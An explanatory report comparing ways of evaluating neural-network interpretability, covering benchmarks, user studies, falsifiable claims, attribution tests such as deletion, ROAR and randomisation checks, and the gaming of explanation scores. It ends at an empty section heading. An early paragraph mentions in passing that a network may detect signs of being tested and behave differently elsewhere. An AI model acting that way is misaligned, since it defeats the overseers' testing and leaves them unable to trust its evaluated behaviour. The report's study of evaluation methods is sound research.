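# What makes a neural network interpretable: metrics, user studies and empirical science compared

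## What the three accounts say and what each one judges

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does well on a set of examples. Engineers choose the procedure and the examples, but nobody writes the rules the finished network follows, and a modern network has far too many weights for anyone to work out the rules by reading them. Interpretability is the study of what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it in roughly this way and contrasts it with behavioural testing, running the network on many inputs and checking what comes out.

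Behavioural testing is easy to run and indispensable, but a network that passes every test may still fail in use. Two networks can give the same outputs on every test while one relies on a sound procedure and the other on a shortcut that fails in new conditions. A network may also detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently elsewhere. So someone who must approve a network for a sensitive use has reason to ask whether anybody understands it, and needs a way to tell real understanding from apparent understanding. Researchers disagree about how to do this.

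*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks by a team at OpenAI, sets out three answers. It gives them no fixed names, so the names used here are this report's own. On the metric-based account, interpretability is what a defined, computable score or benchmark measures. On the user-study account, a network is interpretable to the extent that explanations help people do a task with it. On the empirical-science account, people understand a network to the extent that falsifiable claims about it have survived tests. An "explanation" here is any output that someone offers as an account of the network's behaviour or workings, such as a heatmap, a label for a neuron, a circuit or a paragraph of text.

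### The parts of a network and the ways of probing them

The simplest parts of a network are its neurons, which are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple fixed function, and passes on one number, called its activation. The weights stay the same after training, but activations change with the input, so a researcher who wants to know what a neuron does usually starts by looking at its activation across many inputs.

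A neuron is easy to interpret if it responds to one thing, but many respond to several. InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied, has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, apparently not because of anything they have in common. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Because of them, researchers usually analyse features instead of individual neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. A popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Definitions of a feature vary in strictness. Olah and colleagues count any function that turns the input into a single number. Barez and colleagues also require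 causal relevance, so that turning the feature up or down changes the associated behaviour.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. InceptionV1 has a car-detecting neuron that responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The window and wheel features, the car neuron and the weights between them make up a small circuit.

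An attribution method gives each pixel or word in the input a number for its importance to one output. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) describes this as assigning credit or blame. People usually see the result as a heatmap, which indicates which parts of the input mattered but not how the network used them.

Two kinds of experiment intervene on the network itself. In an ablation, the experimenter replaces a component's activation with a reference value and looks for a change in the output. Zero is the obvious choice, but it is arbitrary and can push the network into a state it never enters in normal use. Using the component's average activation over a set of inputs disrupts the network less. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that this method removes only the information that varies across those inputs.

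In activation patching, the experimenter replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) has a simple case. Run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", where "Paris" should be an unlikely continuation. Then run the Colosseum sentence again with one activation overwritten by its Eiffel Tower value. The patching effect is the difference

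P("Paris") in the patched run − P("Paris") in the Colosseum run,

and a large difference suggests that the component carries information about which monument the sentence names. The experimenter can also patch the other way, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains, patching the Eiffel Tower value in shows what restores the behaviour, while patching the Colosseum value in shows what breaks it.

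### Three standards from three neighbouring fields

Olah and colleagues reached their three answers through the work of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Kuhn distinguished "normal" science, in which a community has a paradigm, from "extraordinary" science, in which it has none, either because one never formed or because a crisis weakened it. A paradigm is a set of recognised achievements that gives researchers model problems and solutions for a time, and they struggle to be productive without one.

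Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that interpretability looked like a field that did not yet have its first paradigm. Its researchers disagreed about what to study, how to study it, and how to evaluate results. Olah and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow, who doubted that the field had the right definitions. The disagreement about evaluation is arguably the worst of these disagreements, because without a shared way of judging results, researchers cannot settle the others by producing a good result.

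In that situation, researchers tend to import the standards of their home fields. Those from deep learning, which relies on benchmarks, wanted a benchmark that would rank interpretability methods by how well they work. Those from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed also borrowing from natural science. A researcher would study the network as a biologist studies an organism, making empirical claims about it that are falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could show them wrong. Their example is a family of neurons they call curve detectors. An experimenter can test whether a neuron detects curves of one orientation by checking whether it barely responds to straight lines and whether, as the image rotates, its response fades while its neighbour in the family takes over.

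The essay gives two reasons why work of this kind was rare. Robustly true claims about a whole network are very hard to make, and the interesting ones are hard even to state formally. Researchers therefore drifted toward standards that measure whether a method is useful, which is easier to establish than whether its results are true. Studying circuits was supposed to get around this. A circuit is small enough that anyone who understands it should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. But researchers can infer little about a network's behaviour from a true statement about a dozen of its features. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about behaviour into statements about circuits. They presented this as a conjecture, and it remains one. Six years later, Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness first among the limits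 of such analyses: a researcher may find one real pathway and be unable to tell how many others contribute.

Kuhn's diagnosis seems to have held up. Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards as still evolving. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) also apply Kuhn, but they identify different paradigms. They divide researchers into those who think only networks designed to be explained can be explained and those who think an ordinary network can be explained after training. This dispute is about where good explanations come from and leaves open how to recognise one. Two papers thus apply Kuhn to the same field and disagree about what its competing paradigms are, which is some evidence that the field has not settled.

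*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) sorts interpretability claims into analytical ones, which a proof can refute; empirical ones, which a controlled benchmark can refute; and "epistemic" ones about whether a human can predict or steer the model, which a user study can refute. This resembles the division in *Zoom In*, but the empirical claims here concern what a whole class of models can compute, not what one trained network does. The paper also states the metric-based account in nearly pure form, holding that, given the premises, a model's degree of interpretability is a formal property that needs no user study.

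### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three kinds of evaluation

The most widely used scheme for evaluating interpretability comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which predates *Zoom In*. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain a system's workings to a person in terms that the person understands. They think some systems don't need it, such as a postal-code sorter, because its mistakes have minor consequences and engineers know the problem well. In their view, interpretability is needed when people cannot fully specify what they want from the system. Safety is one example, because nobody can list every situation in which a system might fail at a complex task, so explanations have to help where complete testing is impossible.

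They then distinguish three kinds of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation uses real people on the real task. If the system is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients and the researcher measures how well they do. The result should be compared with how much explanations written by humans help other people do the same task. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they directly test performance on the task the system is meant to help with.

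Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task, so that lay people can stand in for experts. A participant might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, the participant sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also sees the output and must say what change to the input would produce a different output.

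Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no experiments with people. The researcher chooses a formal property, such as how few input variables a model uses, as a proxy for explanation quality and shows that a new method does better on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, though they also allow it when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical. They observe that much existing work skipped this validation and relied on a sense that "you'll know it when you see it".

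Application-grounded and human-grounded evaluation fall under the user-study account, and functionally-grounded evaluation falls under the metric-based one. The metric-based fit is loose in one respect. For Doshi-Velez and Kim, a score is justified by evidence from people, but a benchmark designer may want to score how well an explanation matches the network, which no experiment with readers can validate. The empirical-science account has no place in the scheme, because none of the three kinds of evaluation requires checking whether the explanation is true of the network.

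Forward simulation can indirectly test whether an explanation is right about the network, since a badly wrong explanation will often lead participants to wrong predictions. But participants predict only outputs, and a mistaken account of the network's internals can still yield correct predictions on the inputs in the study. Reliably helping doctors catch errors also doesn't prove that an explanation got something right about the network, though a defender of application-grounded evaluation might argue that it does. The reason is easier to see after looking at the different things the word "interpretability" covers.

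### One word for several properties

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noticed that papers were calling models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it does not name one property. He argued that people want interpretable models when accuracy on test data fails to capture what matters in use. One of his examples is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat, it would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk.

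He then separated transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information after the fact but may not show how the model works. Transparency comes in three forms. A model has simulatability if a person can work through the whole calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. User studies usually use the word in a weaker sense, to mean how well someone can predict the network's output from the input and an explanation. A model has decomposability if each input, parameter and intermediate step has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it converges to a single solution.

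In practice, a model can have one of these properties and lack another. A linear model, which just adds up weighted inputs, has algorithmic transparency. With thousands of inputs it loses simulatability, and if engineers have built the inputs by elaborate processing, it loses decomposability too. Its weights can also mislead. The link between vaccination and flu risk may come out positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. Lipton even says that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a very deep decision tree. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, however, a deep decision tree is interpretable, and so is the source code of the Linux operating system, however overwhelming a developer may find it. They and Lipton are using the word for different things, which is why Lipton asks that every claim about interpretability fix a definition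 first. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still criticizes researchers for treating interpretability as a single property, and still sorts models by Lipton's three forms of transparency.

Lipton's list covers properties a model can have, while the list in *Zoom In* covers what would count as evidence. A researcher could assess simulatability by counting the nodes in a decision tree or by timing people as they work through it, and the two measurements may not agree.

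### Faithfulness and plausibility

Lipton also warned that post-hoc explanations can be both convincing and misleading. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, turned this warning into a distinction that most later work relies on. They separated plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, from faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the network computes. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons that played no part in the prediction, and does so with more confidence than if there had been no explanation.

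Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings measure an explanation's plausibility and cannot measure its faithfulness, which is a difficulty for the user-study account. A person who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the network would already understand the network and would not need the explanation.

They extend the objection to studies that measure performance, which look safer because nobody has to give an opinion. They imagine a system that shows a heatmap over the words of a text. When the network's answer is right, the heatmap highlights random content words. When the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. As an invented example, suppose the network answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every answer scores 80, while a user who accepts the answers with sensible-looking heatmaps and reverses the others scores 100. These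 explanations do very well under application-grounded evaluation, but they are all false, because the highlighted words had nothing to do with the network's decisions. The example is extreme, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the network is right will improve performance to some degree. The defender's reply therefore fails, because the doctors in a successful study have learned something about when to trust the network but may have learned nothing about how it works.

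Faithfulness is also hard to measure by other means. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about this problem, notes that researchers cannot observe a network's decision process directly and so use various proxies for faithfulness. The proxies rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that perfect faithfulness would probably never be found, because any explanation simpler than the network must lose something. They asked researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that a method could count as faithful enough for a certain model, task or range of inputs.

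### A method, a person and a claim about one network

The three accounts can look like rival answers to a single question, but they pass judgement on different things.

A benchmark result is about a method. If one attribution technique beats another on a standard dataset, researchers have learned how the techniques compare on average over the benchmark's networks and inputs, which probably do not include the network that somebody has to approve. A user study is about certain people doing a certain task with a certain explanation. The result may change if specialists replace the volunteers, or if participants get an hour instead of a minute, even though the network is the same. The empirical-science account concerns a claim about one network, such as "this neuron responds to curves". Whether the claim is true does not depend on who reads it or on the track record of the method that suggested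 it, since good and poor methods can each produce both true and false claims.

Someone deciding about one network needs a claim about that network, whether or not it generalises to others. Generality still matters because studying a network takes a lot of work, and without it that work starts again with each new model. *Zoom In* expressed the hope that the same features and circuits would turn up in network after network, so that researchers could compile something like a periodic table of them. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) takes up the objection that interpretability studies individual cases and need not generalise, and replies that the search for universal circuits suggests otherwise.

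*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It gives an example in which the accounts differ. A network translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but Spanish requires a choice, and the network uses the masculine article *el*. Suppose researchers find a neuron whose activation determines whether *el* appears. Suppose also that in the training sentences all doctors are male and all men are doctors. The researchers could then label the neuron "doctor" or "male". If it is a doctor neuron, the network appears to assign gender by profession, a bias that somebody may want to remove. If it is a male neuron, it only passes on the gender that the sentence supplies,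 and its role in choosing the article is no sign of bias.

Lee and colleagues give no figures, so the ones below are invented. Of 200 training sentences, 100 are about male doctors ("The doctor lost his stethoscope") and 100 are about female teachers ("The teacher lost her keys"). A pronoun shows the gender in each sentence. The neuron fires on 96 of the doctor sentences and 4 of the teacher sentences.

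One metric scores each label by the share of sentences on which it correctly predicts whether the neuron fires. "Doctor" and "male" are both right on the same 96 + 96 = 192 of 200 sentences, or 96%. They tie because they make the same prediction about every sentence, so any other score computed from those predictions would tie as well.

A user study could ask forty volunteers to predict whether the neuron fires on sentences from this set, giving twenty the label "doctor" and twenty the label "male". Volunteers who followed their label would give the same answers in either group, so both groups would score about 96%, apart from slips.

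Even intervening on the network may not distinguish the two labels. Suppose ablating the neuron changes *el* to *la* in 90 of the 100 doctor sentences. This shows that the neuron affects the article, which we would expect under either label. To tell the labels apart, the researchers need sentences that break the link between profession and gender, so they write 50 about female doctors and 50 about male teachers. When they consider all four combinations of profession and gender, they find two more labels that fit the training sentences equally well.

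| Label | Male doctors (training) | Female teachers (training) | Female doctors (new) | Male teachers (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| "male" | fires | silent | silent | fires |
| "doctor or male" | fires | silent | fires | fires |
| "doctor and male" | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| Observed firing (invented) | 96 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 46 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

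On the 100 new sentences, "doctor" is right 93 times and "male" 7 times. "Doctor or male" is right 49 times and "doctor and male" 51 times, no better than guessing. So "doctor", the worrying reading, holds up and the other three fail. If the neuron had fired for the male teachers and not for the female doctors, the conclusion about bias would have been the opposite, even though every result on the training sentences would have been the same.

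As a supporter of metrics could point out, 93% is also a score, and volunteers given the label "male" would also have gone wrong on the new sentences. The empirical-science account adds a rule for choosing those sentences, which is to pick ones on which the rival claims make different predictions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets a related requirement for text explanations, that a check must be able to refute the explanation as well as support it. A benchmark with a fixed dataset meets this requirement only if its designers happened to include the right cases. Here, they would have had to think of female doctors before anyone had proposed the label "male".

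The evidence doesn't yet establish "doctor" either. A neuron that responded to any medical profession, or to words like "stethoscope", could have produced the same 93%. To rule those out, the researchers would need sentences about female nurses and about doctors in non-medical situations, such as losing their keys.

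## Scoring explanations of single predictions

The metric-based account has been applied longest to attribution. There are many attribution methods, and two of them can give very different heatmaps for the same prediction, so researchers needed a way to rank the methods. Usually no one knows what the network used, so a heatmap cannot be checked against a correct answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that asking people which heatmap looks best measures only plausibility. Researchers therefore looked for scores they could compute from the network itself.

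Most of the scored methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. "Gradient times input" multiplies that rate by the input's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, often an all-black image, to the actual input, then multiplies each input's average by its difference from the baseline. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of several noisy copies of the image.

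### The deletion test

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, reasoned that if a heatmap is right about which parts of an image matter, destroying those parts should quickly lower the network's output. Researchers know the simplest form of this test as pixel flipping. The steps are:

1. Rank the regions of the image from most to least important, according to the heatmap.
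2. Record the network's output for the class it predicted.
3. Replace the top-ranked region with random values and record the output again.
4. Do the same with the next region, leaving earlier replacements in place, and continue down the ranking.
5. Average the recorded outputs.

A good ranking makes the output fall early, so a lower average is better.

As a small example, suppose a network computes f = 3a + 2b + c, all three inputs are 1, and deleting an input sets it to 0. Deleting in the order a, b, c gives outputs of 6, 3, 1 and 0, with a mean of 2.5. The reverse order gives 6, 5, 3 and 0, with a mean of 3.5. Over all six possible orders the mean is 3, which is what a random ranking would get in the long run. Samek and colleagues subtract the mean from the starting output so that higher is better:

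AOPC = f(x₀) − [f(x₀) + f(x₁) + … + f(x_L)] / (L + 1)

Here x_k is the image after k deletions, and AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". The score is averaged over many images. In the example, the correct order scores 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 and the reverse order scores 2.5.

The score depends only on the ranking, so a method that gave a, b and c the values 100, 2 and 1 would do as well as one that gave them 3, 2 and 1. The example also works well because the inputs add up. With f = 6ab, again with both inputs at 1, deleting either input gives 0, so both orders produce 6, 0, 0 and a mean of 2. This tie is fair, because the two inputs matter equally. But an attribution of 5 to a and 1 to b also gets the best possible score, although it is misleading. No ranking can show the main fact about this function, that neither input does anything without the other.

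Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections, replacing 100 regions in each image, or about 16% of it. They compared gradient heatmaps with two other methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the neurons of each layer in turn until every pixel has a share, scored highest on all three collections. Gradient heatmaps did worse than a random ranking on one collection. Several of the researchers had invented the winning method, but they argued that the test did not favour it, because the test's only assumption is that a good heatmap ranks pixels by relevance.

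### Retraining after deletion

The output may fall in step 3 because the network has lost information it needed, or because the altered image is unlike any in its training data. A photograph with squares of random noise in it is a strange input, and a network can fail on strange inputs for reasons unrelated to which squares the experimenter replaced.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this second effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier correctly classified 76.68% of the test images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network from scratch on images damaged in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. So the damaged images still contained most of the information needed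 to classify them, and most of the original drop occurred because they were unlike the images the first network was trained on.

In Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the experimenter computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy is supposed to indicate better heatmaps. They tested this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put those 4 last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

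On real images, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network) all did worse than a random choice of pixels, at every level of removal and on all three datasets. SmoothGrad did no better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy heatmaps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better. When Hooker and colleagues squared the basic heatmaps before ranking the pixels, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. Squaring moves pixels with large negative values from the bottom of the ranking to the top, so part of the methods' poor performance seems to come from how the benchmark ranked the pixels.

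A deeper problem is that ROAR evaluates a different network from the one that produced the heatmaps, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a network might diagnose a disease from X-rays by using a hospital's watermark. A faithful heatmap would highlight the watermark, but a network retrained without it may learn to use the lungs instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give the heatmap a low score even though it correctly showed what the original network used. Hooker and colleagues expect accuracy to fall suddenly once all copies of redundant information are gone, but that fall would not show which copy the original network had used.

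A heatmap's ROAR score also seems to depend on its shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo removed pixels from bird photographs without looking at any network. A retrained network still reached 61.95% accuracy after they removed 90% of the pixels at random, but only 5.33% after they removed a single random rectangle covering 90% of the image. ROAR would rate the rectangle as a far better explanation, although neither choice of pixels carries any information about a network. Removing scattered pixels leaves enough of the image for a network to fill in the gaps, while removing a solid block can remove the whole bird.

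Song and colleagues then blurred real heatmaps before running the benchmark. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the network. One kind of blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another improved it in 74. The figures were similar for ROAD, a later benchmark designed to fix some of ROAR's faults. Some of the improvements were small, and the experiments covered only images, where neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

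They also prove that a heatmap can score better after losing all its information about the network. In their example, each image has two pixels, each randomly black or white, and its label is the colour of the first. The original heatmap marks one pixel or the other, depending on the network. When it marks the second, removing that pixel leaves the label readable from the first. Replacing every heatmap with one that always marks the first pixel gives a perfect score, because removing that pixel always destroys the label. But the new heatmap is the same for every network, so it contains no information about the network it is supposed to explain.

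This makes the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. The two methods may have found what the network uses, or may have benefited from the shape of what they removed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found a hint of the second possibility when smoothing the heatmaps of its own method brought their ROAR performance level with the two leading methods.

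### Randomising the network

A check that takes much less work is to damage the network and see whether the heatmap over the image (also called a saliency map) changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two versions. In one, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so if its heatmaps look like those of a properly trained network, the heatmaps cannot be explaining how images relate to their labels.

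Plain gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps stayed practically the same while the weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues compare these two methods to an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that outlines objects without using any network. Its outlines look like a sensible explanation because people expect a bird classifier to use the edges of the bird.

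After randomisation, many pixels in the heatmaps from integrated gradients and gradient times input switched between positive and negative, but the bird remained visible. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the image remains visible even when the gradient is noise. An analyst judging by eye could easily accept such a heatmap from a network that had learned nothing.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how general these verdicts are, reporting that they depend on the data. It tested images that contained more than one object but whose label depended on only one of them. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced clearly different heatmaps for a random network, so it passed. A plausible reason is that when a photograph has one object in the middle, a heatmap has little else to highlight, whether or not the network is trained.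 The original failure still stands, since the heatmaps for the ImageNet network did not depend on the weights. But a pass or a fail applies to a method on a certain kind of task, so anyone who relies on a heatmap should run the check on their own network and data.

Passing the weight test also proves less than researchers sometimes claim. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs it on a new image classifier, finds little similarity between the heatmaps before and after the weights are changed, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. But a method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would pass too, because the pattern would change with the weights. The test can rule out a heatmap that has nothing to do with the network, much as comparisons with random networks do for other kinds of findings, but it cannot show that a heatmap is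 right.

### Disagreement between methods and between scores

The tests above disagree about which methods are good, so the choice of method depends on the choice of test. Plain gradients pass the randomisation tests but do worse than a random choice of pixels in ROAR. On one of Hooker and colleagues' datasets, photographs of birds, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored highest in ROAR when they used guided backpropagation, which failed the randomisation tests. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, also notes that some methods do very well on other metrics but do not depend on the model.

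Attribution methods also disagree with each other. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They mostly cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

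Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement and applied them to six explanation methods. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of their top 11 words at the same rank. For a network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations on multiple cases, so they tended to order the inputs in opposite ways. The methods agreed more on which five inputs were most important, but that measure could not fall below 60%, because two lists of five drawn from the dataset's seven inputs must share at least three.

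The highest and lowest rank correlations between explanation methods were both on images. The correlation was about 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which score large patches, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

Disagreement does not prove that a method is wrong, because the methods may measure different things. The earlier function f = 3a + 2b + c has an output of 17 when a = 1, b = 2 and c = 10. The gradient is 3, 2, 1, which ranks a first and c last. Gradient times input gives 3, 4, 10, which reverses the order, and so does integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. The gradient correctly gives the effect of a small change in each input, and the other two correctly give each input's contribution to the output. Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data match this pattern. Gradient and SmoothGrad agreed closely, as did gradient times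 input and integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

A deletion test that sets inputs to zero favors the ranking by contribution. Deleting c first gives 17, 7, 3, 0, with a mean of 6.75, while deleting a first gives 17, 14, 10, 0, with a mean of 10.25. Anyone who uses this test to pick a method has chosen to judge methods by how well they rank contributions, perhaps without meaning to.

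Practitioners seem to have no good way of resolving such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed users pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the users either applied an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that the methods agree more. However, this changes the network being explained, and two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

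### Why a correct contribution can mislead

People often use attribution to find out what would happen if an input changed. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and an auditor whether a watermark affects a diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the most popular methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

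Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the network is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method whose formula comes from game theory. People often prefer these methods because the two properties sound like guarantees of quality.

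An example with a single input x, a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1 shows the problem. Because there is only one input, completeness fixes its attribution at f(1) − f(0). The outputs of the three invented networks below follow straight lines between the points given and continue in the same direction past x = 1.

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution to x | Effect of raising x a little |
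|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | output falls |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no change |

If x is income and the output is the chance of a loan, the attribution is the same for an applicant whose chance would rise with a slightly higher income, one whose chance would rise with a slightly lower income, and one whose chance would not change. The attribution depends on how the network behaves at the baseline, far from the applicant's income, but the applicant is asking how it behaves near that income.

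Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works for networks with many inputs. Suppose a user looks only at the attribution and must decide whether raising an input would raise the output. Let sensitivity be the chance that the user answers yes when the true answer is yes, and specificity the chance of answering no when it is no, each taken for the network on which the user does worst. For any complete and linear method and any rule the user might follow,

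sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution offers no guarantee of doing better than that.

The result requires a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also requires a class of possible networks rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks can do and linear models cannot. Because it concerns the worst case over all the networks in the class, it doesn't prove that integrated gradients is useless on any particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether explanation methods could show whether to raise or lower an input, and whether the output depended on it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better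 on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result is about single pixels, though, and most people would want to ask about larger regions.

For very small changes to an input, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to that input, as its definition suggests. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and recording what the network does. For example, an auditor worried about a watermark can edit it and see how the output changes. This takes more computation than one heatmap, but it directly tests whether the watermark affects the prediction.

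*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) claims an impossibility result for much simpler functions, with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs. For 6ab, the pair would get a score of 6, not divided between a and b.

### Raising a score on purpose

Blurring a heatmap improves its ROAR score by accident, but people can also inflate explanation scores deliberately, as Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) They studied two scores for explanations that highlight words in a text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the network's output when the experimenter removes the highlighted words. Sufficiency depends on how much the output falls when only those words remain.

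Both scores rely on texts with words missing, which the network is never given in normal use, so its behaviour on them can change unnoticed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive, and 0.7 once the highlighted words are removed. Comprehensiveness is 0.2. If a developer altered the network to give 0.1 whenever a text had those gaps, comprehensiveness would rise to 0.8, while every complete review still got the same prediction with the same words highlighted. Hsia and colleagues report that they could raise both scores dramatically in this way without changing predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. They also found that a simple method could inflate a rival set of scores, EVAL-X, without limit by encoding the predicted label in the explanation, although EVAL-X was designed to prevent this.

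For a safety decision, this matters most when the developer who reports the score can also change the network. An outside assessor could reduce the risk by choosing the removal method after the developer has handed over the network, but the problem of strange inputs would remain.

### What the scores are good for

The deletion test takes little computation and needs no participants or retraining. In 2015, Samek and colleagues could run two configurations on 5,040 images in about 36 hours on one workstation. Another team with the same network and images can repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same number, which is rarely true of a study with people. Randomising the weights takes even less computation. ROAR takes much more. Hooker and colleagues built 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 networks in all.

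Anyone who uses such a score assumes that the replacement values are neutral, that a ranking of separate inputs can describe what the network does, and that an average over a test set is informative about the prediction being explained. Researchers have recently recommended checking assumptions like these instead of trusting a ranking of methods. Song and colleagues, citing a 2025 literature review by Canha and colleagues, warn against ranking methods by ROAR alone and recommend publishing a measure of each heatmap's blurriness next to its score. In their own data, differences in blurriness accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. They are also concerned that a bias in the score could carry over into claims about how the network works, because researchers now use attribution as a step in larger analyses,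 including the search for circuits.

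## Scoring neurons and circuits

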